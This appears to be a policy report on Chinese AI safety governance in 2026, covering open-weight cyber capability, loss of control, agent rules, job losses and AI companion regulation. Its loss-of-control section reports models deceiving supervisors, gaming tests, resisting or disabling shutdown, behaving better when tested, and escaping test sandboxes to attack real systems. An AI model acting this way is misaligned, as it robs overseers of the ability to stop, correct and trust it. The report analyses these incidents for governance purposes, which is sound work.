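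Chinese developers have mixed views on open source. At the state-backed World Internet Conference in November 2026, whose theme was open source, a DeepSeek researcher said that openness could amplify safety problems and that the company was considering restricting some abilities. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, the researcher also said that closed models carry risks.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a test case

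Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights, even though the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. British and American government testers reported this finding in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. However, K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, whereas the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20.

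Before releasing the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error. It kept general coding material. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that a model was trained to refuse to share, but it can bring out less from a model that never saw the material, unless someone supplies the missing data and trains the model on it.

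To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Both had to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the following results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
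| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3, because the rest came with general improvements in coding. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but does not stop it as long as general coding skill keeps improving.

Moonshot met its narrower aim of not releasing open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. On ExploitBench, a separate test of how well models exploit flaws, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists scores of 74.7 for K3.1 Pro and 83 to 100 for three closed American models. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts also lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's open rival to below it.

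The capability of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, is a more relevant measure for criminals who cannot get access to the best closed models. Colville reports that the evaluator Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model, and that the model refused none of the questions on safety grounds. Refusals might stop a casual user, though a skilled one could remove them by modifying the weights.

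The model's size gives some protection for now. The weights, which Moonshot published in early November, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when heavily compressed, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. But a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware, and later models may have the same skill at a smaller size.

Other Chinese developers have taken precautions. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, but this is weaker evidence of concern about misuse. Webster thought Alibaba had most likely withheld an earlier Qwen model for business reasons, since it also sells cloud services.

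Ding and Anderson link the cuts to the Chinese government's proposed ban on exporting AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure and government networks. The draft ban can hardly be the whole explanation for Moonshot's cuts, because the commerce ministry published it on 16 October, only a week before the launch, when Moonshot must have already settled its training data. The company may have known about the ban in advance or been responding to the criticism of K3. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, gave a more practical reason in Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026), calling the removal of offensive material a good balance between cost and effectiveness.

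### Do Chinese rules neglect catastrophic misuse?

Remler argues that China's AI governance is "an instrument of political control" and is not about safety in the Western sense. The binding rules give this argument considerable support, because they define prohibited content in detail but set no comparable limit on a model's ability to hack or assist with weapons. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who helped shape China's AI rules, told an interviewer that regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system cause harm. Such regulation depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, according to ChinAI's summary.

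CAICT acknowledged in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Chinese safeguards against attack have lagged behind American ones. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions.

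But Remler's conclusion is too broad. Many rules against fraud, impersonation and obscene material protect ordinary people, and a government interested only in political control would have little reason to test whether amateurs can obtain attack code. Official attention to severe misuse increased in 2026. In version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 committed to studying shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. The commerce ministry's draft specifically names AI-driven malware generation. If the draft takes effect, China will have a binding rule aimed at a dangerous AI capability, though it will govern exports and not what developers may build.

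China tolerates open weights even though users can strip out a model's political restrictions along with its other safeguards. Webster thinks officials are probably confident that identity checks and surveillance on Chinese platforms would catch anyone who used such a model to mobilise large numbers of people. That would let them allow open release without caring any less about political content, so their tolerance of open weights need not be further evidence against Remler.

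The claim of neglect was fair for binding law in December 2026, but it poorly described what regulators and companies were working on. It is also more accurate for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks, where Chinese institutions have published test results and developers have changed their products. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' biological abilities would soon be advanced enough to do harm.

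Webster thinks a demonstration of such harm, even in a laboratory, could push Beijing towards new controls, possibly required filtering or refusals rather than a ban on open weights. Filtering may work better for biology than it did for Moonshot if dangerous biological skill depends on a small body of specialised material. If that skill grows out of general scientific ability, as hacking skill seems to grow out of general coding ability, filtering will run into the same problem again.

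## Malfunction and loss of control

An AI system can do serious harm without an attacker. It may get a fact wrong, break a rule to finish a job or, in the extreme case, keep operating when nobody can stop it. International reports count all of these as malfunction, but they need different remedies, and Chinese officials have not treated them with equal urgency.

The Chinese term *shikong* (失控, "out of control") blurs the differences. In version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 applies it both to a single warehouse robot and to the behaviour of AI agents in general. The English term "loss of control" is hardly more precise. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that it covers concerns ranging from present-day risks to threats to human existence, and from a sudden escape to a slow decline in human power.

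### Failure, deviation and loss of control

In an ordinary failure, a system stays within its task but does it badly. The most familiar example is false output. CAICT measured false output rates of more than 10% for language models and more than 30% for multimodal models, which also handle material such as images (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*, 2026). CAICT doubts that developers can eliminate false output, and adds that progress in mathematics and coding often comes with a drop in factual accuracy.

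Bias and fragility are ordinary failures too. CAICT cites an American lawsuit alleging that a recruitment tool from the software company Workday rejected applicants over 40 within seconds. Fragility may cause a robot to misjudge where an object is when the light changes or something blocks its camera.

In deviation, by contrast, the system may perform very well but pursues its task beyond the limits that people have set. Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, calls this "behavioural overreach" in *AI越界警示* (2026), an article for Xinhua. Hu's examples include models that fetch test answers from outside instead of solving the problem, models that recognise a risk and carry on anyway, and models that deceive their supervisors. Hu thinks one cause is training that rewards models for finishing a task with too little regard for how they finish it.

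More capable models may fail less often but still deviate more from intended behavior. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised improper actions as legitimate, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The newsletter also describes a study in which the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Stronger reasoning did not lower the rate, but it shifted the misconduct from deception towards open rule-breaking that the models tried to justify. Because the researchers designed the tasks to provoke misconduct, the rates are weak evidence of how often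 agents misbehave in everyday work.

Loss of control begins when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever the system is doing. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that evaluates AI models, separates "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. This distinction is useful because an agent can break a rule while its operators can still switch it off. Operators can also lose control of a system that has broken no rule, for example if its off switch fails.

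### A surgical robot and an agent that will not stop

TC260 does not use these three terms as headings in version 3.0. The table shows where each situation falls under that version's entries, and includes two invented cases as a test.

| Situation | Place in Framework 3.0 | Surgical robot | Agent told to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | Inherent risks (models, algorithms); for robots, application risks (embodied AI) | Glare hides the edge of a tumour and the robot cuts in the wrong place | The agent misreads the message and carries on |
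| Deviation | Inherent risks, under behaviour that departs from expectations; also application risks (agents, cybersecurity) | The robot exceeds its force limit in order to finish the cut | The agent registers the order and keeps working |
| Lasting loss of control | Derivative risks | No realistic case, since staff can cut the power | Copies of the agent run on machines that nobody can find or switch off |

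A wrong cut by a surgical robot is an easy case because it can be fixed without a theory of the robot's goals. TC260 mentions surgery by name and lists false decisions by the underlying model, perception errors, flawed control software and faulty hardware as possible causes.

Now suppose the surgeon presses the emergency stop, but a hardware fault keeps the arm moving for a few seconds until a nurse unplugs the robot. People have literally lost control of it during that time, but the cause is still an ordinary failure. The hospital needs a more reliable emergency stop, and research into power-seeking AI would not help prevent this failure.

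An agent that keeps running after being told to stop is harder to classify, because it may have misunderstood the instruction or refused it. TC260's item on behaviour that departs from expectations covers refusal, and the accompanying box includes reports of models that changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. CAICT cites experiments by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, despite instructions to allow it.

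These tests showed deviation but not loss of control, because the researchers could still end the experiment. But TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a system and whether safety tests are valid. A model that behaves better when it detects a test can pass the checks meant to show it is controllable, and operators might discover the problem only after giving it wider permissions.

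Hu writes that behaviour resembling deception can do real damage, even though it does not prove humanlike intent. A regulator can leave open whether such a model "wants" to survive and investigate which limit the agent crossed and whether the stop command worked.

The Framework puts refusal to shut down and escape from human control in different classes, each with its own countermeasures. This separation is a drawback because the first could develop into the second if an agent that resists shutdown also gains the means to run elsewhere. A company that treats refusal as an engineering fault and escape as someone else's responsibility could miss the connection.

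### The May 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026, before version 3.0 came out, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their policy on agents. They had in mind OpenClaw, an agent with system-level access to a user's computer, which became very popular early that year and prompted several warnings from cybersecurity authorities.

In The Standard's translation, the policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed the risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" to agents' autonomy and extensive permissions. Listing the last two separately suggests that the CAC distinguishes an agent that oversteps once from one that its operator can no longer steer. Both loss-of-control phrases concern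 products in use rather than an AI that competes with humanity for power.

Developers are to improve the ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. For example, an agent might pay refunds for an online shop, with a limit of 500 yuan per customer. Detection means noticing that it has started to exceed the limit. Staff can intervene by having a person handle the next payment, and block the agent by withdrawing its access to the shop's account. Recovery means getting the money back and correcting the records.

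A Tianjin University team built AIR, a system that detects an incident while an agent is running, guides the agent through containment and repair, and writes a new rule to prevent similar failures. In tests on coding, computer-use and robotic agents, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage. However, AIR relies on the agent to help clean up with its own tools, so it is better suited to an agent that has made a mistake than to one that conceals what it is doing. Hu asks for safeguards that work independently of the model, and points out that writing "do not go online" in a prompt is no substitute for isolating the network.

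The policy also says that users should know about the decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say. This is simple when an agent proposes to book one flight but much harder when it takes hundreds of small steps an hour. A user who must approve each step gains little from having an agent, and one who approves them all without reading is not really making the decisions. Version 3.0 of the Framework reserves human approval for high-risk actions, and Hu would require it where money, important data or production equipment is at stake.

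The policy is legally weak. Its formal title is "Implementation Opinions", and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it guidelines. It ranks below a departmental rule, so the CAC cannot fine a company just for ignoring it. Outlook India, drawing on Reuters, reports that the rules "require" developers to improve the four abilities, but the passage on tools is softer in the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. It refers to developing tools and "enhancing capabilities", and sets no deadline or minimum performance. Existing statutes still apply, so a company whose agent leaks personal data could be penalized under the law on personal information.

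The three agencies also want AI agents to be widely used. The policy implements the State Council's "AI+" plan, which aims for new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% adoption by 2027. Officials are therefore building the controls while encouraging mass use, and the policy supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security.

### The mandatory standard and TC260's list of threats

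The most important binding measure is still being drafted, so agent providers do not yet have to meet it. In July 2026 the Standardization Administration approved a project called "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications" (plan number 20263116-Q-252). China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre lead the drafting, and the CAC oversees it, according to the People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). The newspaper and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, both call it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety.

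Once in force, it would give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical testing. The newspaper cites information leaks, runaway permissions, tool abuse and drift from the user's intent as the dangers that prompted it. The drafters want to turn general red lines into requirements that a laboratory can check, which favours dangers such as excess permissions over open-ended ones such as an agent's long-term aims.

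The standard concentrates on agents offered to the public. The break-ins that alarmed officials in the summer of 2026 happened during developers' tests, before a product reached any customer, so the standard could make released agents safer without making those tests safer. Hu concedes that Chinese methods for evaluating the research and testing stage, and for evaluating dangerous autonomous abilities, still need work.

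In a companion measure, China published seven national standards in June 2026 on how agents identify themselves, find one another and call tools. etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布* (2026) reports that the market regulator plans to make the part on identity codes mandatory when the time is right. These codes help investigators find out whose agent caused damage, but they do not prevent the damage.

Much of the groundwork comes from a 90-page TC260 report on agents, which AI Safety in China summarised in spring 2026. TC260 divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and links eleven security threats to these four abilities, with countermeasures for each threat. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread from one system to the next. For example, an agent with a corrupted memory can make a bad plan and then carry it out without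 error.

TC260 also proposes eight new standards and gives six of them priority over the next one to two years. They include standards for security testing, connections between agents, teams of agents and the classification of agent applications. A general security framework is first on the list and is expected to appear soonest, according to the newsletter. Only a few of the countermeasures, including limits on autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in a running system, suggest a concern with human control as such. This is a reasonable order of work for products that people already use, but the engineering advice is most detailed for failures and modest deviations and least detailed for the case where intervention itself stops working.

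### From "medium-low" to "high vigilance"

Official interest in loss of control has been uneven. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", as ChinAI notes. By the first quarter of 2025, the published update contained only results on false output. The Framework's coverage, however, expanded over the same period. Version 1.0 already said that AI might one day seek power, and version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), the cybersecurity scholar Hong Yanqing says version 2.0's principle on control is meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

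According to AI Safety in China, CAICT then ranked the risks in its report of 24 November 2025 by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe and likely harms from current systems came first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they were likely but less serious. CAICT gave a "medium-low" ranking to AI self-awareness and loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It considered the potential harm very severe, but thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

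That method lowers the rank of this kind of catastrophe while the technology is immature, and by the time the technology matures there may be little time left to prepare. The call for monitoring partly makes up for this weakness, provided that somebody raises the rank when the evidence changes.

New evidence on loss of control emerged in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, investigated a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. In August, the American company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached information outside a British test environment, according to the United Daily News' *月之暗面AI模型突破測試沙盒* (2026). Xi Jinping had told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports.

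On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, presented five areas of AI risk at a press conference before the national cybersecurity week. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* lists them in English as inherent weaknesses, control of models, evolving threats from agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony". On control of models, Wang described frontier models that had left their test environments and attacked real production systems. In Jiemian's Chinese account, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), which is stronger than the English, Wang says that the risk of *extreme* loss of control is emerging and calls for high vigilance.

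CAICT's "medium-low" and Wang's "high vigilance", just over nine months apart, are not quite comparable and do not necessarily show a reversal. CAICT is a research institute under MIIT, while Wang works for the regulator, whose own Framework had included loss of control since 2024. CAICT was ranking a hypothetical danger from AGI, whereas Wang was reacting to incidents that had just happened, in a passage mostly about cyberattacks. An official responsible for network security would worry about a model that breaks into production systems even if it posed no wider threat to human control.

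CAICT's later work is a better comparison. Its January 2026 report treated shutdown refusal and deception in tests as controllability problems in current models. By October CAICT had run replication tests, and Hu reported that under certain conditions some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. But Hu wrote that the incidents do not prove AI is generally out of control or conscious. He also noted that some of the tests were run with the safeguards found in public products switched off, so they do not measure everyday risk.

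So CAICT has changed its view of what present models do. Its staff have now reproduced deviation, and Hu speaks of a window for action before the risk spreads at scale. On lasting loss of control, the shift looks more like one of emphasis, since Chinese institutions had already acknowledged the danger and Hu's article does not claim that it is imminent. Wang does connect the two with the word "extreme", treating the test incidents as early signs of something worse. TC260 goes a little further in the preface to version 3.0, calling for vigilance over whether self-improving AI will develop faster than people can foresee or control, or in a direction they did not choose.

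China has kept to its usual methods in response. Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". Channel NewsAsia reports that policymakers in Beijing generally regard AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. They have not proposed a broad slowdown or independent monitors inside AI companies. Hu proposes stricter measures than those now being drafted, including independent testing before highly autonomous models are released, fresh assessments whenever a model gains new tools or permissions, and clear responsibility for the safety of high-risk training and tests.

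## Systemic risk: harms to society, employment and supply chains

AI can harm society even when nobody misuses it and every system works as intended. International reports call this systemic risk. Chinese officials worry about many of the same effects, but TC260 classifies most of them as "derivative risks", and Chinese texts often use "systemic" to mean something else.

### Different meanings of "systemic"

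The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic" for the effects of AI's wide use, whereas the EU AI Act applies the term to particular models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act's systemic-risk obligations fall on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market. The site's examples include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, both since overtaken. Companies use the term similarly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes "systemic risk modelling" that informs how the company evaluates its models before deployment.

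Chinese texts use the word "systemic" in at least two other ways, one of which concerns linked machines. In version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 warns that when warehouse robots, connected vehicles or drone swarms work together, a fault in one can spread and become a "systemic" risk.

Systemic risk also concerns political and social order. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, writes that AI "systemically" affects China's political security, and gives the example of hostile forces using AI to mass-produce rumours. Legal scholars at Nanjing University proposed a model AI law in April 2026 that classes AI as high-risk if its capacity for mass dissemination or "social mobilization" may trigger systemic risk, AI Safety in China reports.

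Suppose a warehouse robot reports the wrong position, the other robots reroute around it, and the whole site jams. TC260 would call this a systemic risk because the fault spread from machine to machine. The international scheme would class it as a malfunction whose effects stayed inside one building. The EU definition of systemic risk would not cover it if the robots ran on ordinary control software.

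| Event | Systemic in the international sense? | Systemic in the EU sense? | Systemic in a Chinese sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot's fault jams a warehouse | No, a malfunction | No, with ordinary software | Yes, linked machines |
| Many firms stop hiring junior writers because ordinary models can draft text | Yes | No | Not in either sense above; TC260 calls job losses derivative |
| One of the most capable models helps a group build a weapon | No, misuse | Yes | Only if it threatens political or social order |
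| A foreign group floods Chinese platforms with fake videos | Mainly misuse | Only if the danger comes from a top model's capabilities | Yes, political order |

Two governments could therefore agree to cooperate on systemic risk while one had job losses in mind and the other foreign propaganda.

### Employment

The State Council has addressed AI's effect on jobs several times, mostly through plans and guidance. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 called for stronger assessment of employment risks, as Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* (2026) notes. In June 2026, its five-year employment plan ordered the state to track how AI creates and destroys jobs, according to The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority*.

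The most detailed document is dated 16 October 2026 and came out a week later. According to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026), it contains 18 tasks in six areas, including training, labour rights and early warning of job losses. The main proposal for companies is an "unemployment buffer period". A firm that introduces AI on a large scale would tell affected workers in advance and help them retrain or move to other roles.

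The Chinese text quoted by IT之家 encourages (*guli*, 鼓励) companies to explore such a system, although 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*, a Taiwanese news report, says they must. A company that gives no warning has not broken a rule on buffer periods, though it may still be liable under ordinary labour law.

In areas where the state controls market access, officials must assess the employment risks of AI projects that could significantly affect jobs, according to *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026). They must also add AI to the existing system for preventing mass unemployment. The State Council wants caution over the scope and pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries, and priority for using AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. This caution is in tension with the "AI+" plan's high adoption target.

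The evidence of harm so far is uneven. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* reports that the number of live-action short dramas made for phones fell by about 75% between the first quarters of consecutive years. The industry increasingly uses generative AI, but the figure is for series rather than jobs. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students was high, at 18% in September 2026, but this was only 0.3 percentage points above a year earlier, so it shows no sudden effect from AI.

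Economists interviewed for Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* (2026) were more worried about timing. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore said that new technology can replace workers quickly, while the industries that might employ them take time to appear. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit said that if every company uses AI to cut costs, total demand may fall and leave them all worse off. Cars replaced carriages but created demand for long-distance travel, and Xu said it was not yet clear what new demand AI would create. A buffer period gives workers time while new industries develop, but it does little to prevent the fall in demand that Xu described.

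### Ethics, independent thought and unequal access

On 2 April 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies published binding measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they start. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. An institution may pay an outside service centre to do the review. Some high-risk projects, including certain ones that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, also need a second review by experts. A centre may not carry out both reviews of the same project.

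A committee can stop a harmful experiment, but it judges one project at a time, so it is less suited to dealing with effects that build up across society. For example, a thousand tutoring apps might each pass review even if pupils who used them all day learned to think less for themselves.

TC260 lists weaker independent learning among the derivative risks, but this does not appear to have led to a specific binding AI rule. The new rules on AI companions exclude learning and education services, so they do not apply when a pupil has a homework assistant write every essay.

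Unequal access to AI between countries is also a matter for policy rather than domestic rules. TC260 warns that uneven AI development upsets the balance of defensive and offensive capabilities in cyberspace. A Chinese regulator cannot fix that by giving orders to Chinese companies, and the government responds mainly through diplomacy.

### The rules on AI companions

Chinese regulators have treated emotional dependence in more detail than any other effect. An AI companion is a chatbot with a personality, such as a virtual girlfriend, that people talk to for company or comfort. The CAC and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on these services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The measures are a departmental rule based on the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information and on the regulation protecting minors online, according to Article 1 in City-Yuwa's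 Japanese translation (2026).

The rules cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the rules probably do not apply to providers based abroad, because the text does not address this.

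Providers may not design a service to replace real social contact or to cause addiction. They may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or manipulate them into decisions against their own interests. They must tell users they are talking to AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this in a pop-up and show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop at once, so a virtual partner may not plead with the user to stay.

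If a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If it detects a threat to life, such as an intention to commit suicide, or a threat of major financial loss, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Nobody may offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors, even with their parents' consent. Other companion services may accept children under 14 only if a parent or guardian agrees. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending. These rules depend on providers knowing users' ages. *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary published on Huanqiu, points out that the earlier modes for minors were often a formality and that teenagers could easily get round them.

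The agencies changed several provisions after publishing a draft in December 2025.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Humanlike services that interact emotionally with users | Only *ongoing* emotional interaction, with everyday tools excluded |
| User at risk of suicide | A person must take over manually | "Necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
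| Use by minors | One mode for all minors | Separate modes by age group, parental consent under 14, and a ban on virtual partners and relatives |
| Encouraged uses | Cultural projects and care for the elderly | Childcare and support for people with special needs added |

The first two changes made compliance easier. A service with millions of users would have needed trained staff on call day and night to take over conversations. AI Safety in China had predicted that the agencies would drop requirements that were hard to meet at that scale. The replacement gives less protection to a person in danger, because an emergency contact may be asleep or may be the person the user is trying to get away from.

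A provider must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessment has been done. The fines specific to these rules are at most RMB 200,000 (about US$30,000), even where a violation endangers someone's health and causes harm. An order to suspend the service is a more serious threat to a large company.

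When the rules took effect on 15 July, they led China's two largest AI platforms to close their customised persona services at ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Millions of users had built relationships with these characters. The closures removed a possible source of dependence, but losing a companion so quickly may itself have been painful for people who were already dependent.

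Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin writes that the American laws let users choose their own relationships with AI and intervene mainly to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and also tries to protect their ties to other people. This makes it closer to a rule on systemic risk, because it addresses how social life changes when many people prefer chatbots to other people.

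The final rules also have critics in China. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the definitions need work and that the rules identify vulnerable people too crudely. They want the rules to take account of a user's mental condition and to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. A lonely or depressed 30-year-old may be at greater risk than a contented 17-year-old, but checking users' mental condition would require companies to collect even more sensitive information about them.

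### Export controls as a safety risk

TC260's entry on supply cut-offs is the hardest to fit into the international categories. In it, TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using technological monopoly and export controls to create barriers to development and of maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain. TC260 classes the resulting shortages of chips, software, tools and services as an inherent risk, alongside invented facts and biased algorithms.

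The one-sentence entry does not explain why supply chain risk is classed as an inherent risk. It arguably fits TC260's definition of inherent risk as technical defects or weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the operating environment. A hospital whose diagnostic system depends on a single foreign supplier has such a weakness. Known flaws go unfixed if the supplier stops sending security updates, and without spare parts the hospital may have to run the system on failing hardware or switch it off while patients need it. The placement also seems less strange in Chinese, because *anquan* covers security of supply as naturally as accidents.

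One objection is that TC260 has turned a trade dispute into a safety category. A faulty chip is dangerous whoever sells it, but an export control is a foreign government's decision, and lifting it would not fix a defect in any model. "Barriers to development" is an economic complaint. Governments can also restrict exports for safety reasons, as China's own proposed ban on exporting AI attack tools would, and a foreign customer could call that a supply cut-off too.

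A supply cut-off belongs in a safety framework if it makes an existing system more dangerous. It does in the hospital, where the engineering advice to keep spare parts and have a second source would be the same if an earthquake had closed the supplier's factory. A laboratory that cannot buy the newest chips for its next model suffers a commercial loss, but its existing products are no less safe, so its problem is better treated as industrial policy. TC260's wording covers both situations.

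The international scheme has no category for the cut-off itself, because nobody has used AI to do harm, no system has failed yet, and the shortage does not come from the wide use of AI. If the hospital's system later breaks down, that is a malfunction, and the export control is one of its causes. The difference between the international scheme and TC260's list matters to diplomats because a government that accepted the whole list as a basis for safety cooperation would also be accepting China's complaint about chip controls.

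### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin made the same complaint in an article for a CAC magazine, which posted it on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) read it as criticism of the United States, which Chen did not name. The table compares Chen's six risks, as set out in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), with the main headings of the Framework.

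| Chen's risk | Closest place in Framework 3.0 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to political security through deepfakes, fake accounts and rumours | Application: content and opinion | Chen blames "hostile forces"; TC260 also lists information cocoons, which need no enemy |
| Stronger cyberattacks | Application: cybersecurity | TC260 adds attacks that agents start on their own |
| Theft and leaks of secrets | Inherent: data; application: agents | Chen stresses foreign spies and Chinese users of foreign AI products |
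| Technological monopoly | Inherent: supply chain | Chen adds control of industry standards and closed-source ecosystems |
| Strain on social governance | Inherent: algorithms and data; derivative: society and ethics | Chen adds that laws and ethical rules lag behind the technology |
| Changes in warfare | No main heading | Chen cites AI's role in the US-Israeli conflict with Iran |

The lists overlap most on content, hacking and leaks. The risks on Chen's list are largely threats from an adversary, and some are very specific. The article cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that finding software flaws has become an industrial process. It also mentions open-source agents such as OpenClaw, known in China as "the lobster", whose flaws can let outsiders operate a user's device remotely.

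The fifth risk is the closest to systemic risk in the international sense. Chen warns that opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify existing prejudice, that abuse of personal information may destroy users' trust, and that automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible. But the six risks do not include job losses, emotional dependence or AI escaping human control. TC260 covers all three, and a senior CAC official had warned of extreme loss of control less than two weeks earlier.

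Chen's job probably explains much of this. The Ministry of State Security handles espionage and political security, while other agencies deal with employment and chatbots. The list is therefore better evidence of what the security service watches for than of how the government as a whole ranks AI risks.

Chen's proposals go beyond counter-espionage. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister wants a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, more research on Chinese chips and software, and faster progress on laws covering the research, development, use and oversight of AI.

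## What Chinese law on AI requires, and the unfinished AI law

The State Council had been planning a general AI law for more than three years when Chen asked for faster progress on AI laws. China does not have such a law yet, and its main binding rule for chatbots and image generators is still a provisional one from 2023.

### The Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Under Article 2, the measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China.

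Article 4 sets out the general duties of both providers and users of these services. It starts with the ban on illegal content. Providers must also take effective measures against discrimination when they choose training data, design algorithms and run the service. They must respect intellectual property and trade secrets, and may not use an advantage in data or algorithms to build a monopoly. They may not endanger anyone's physical or mental health or infringe rights such as privacy and reputation. They must also take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable.

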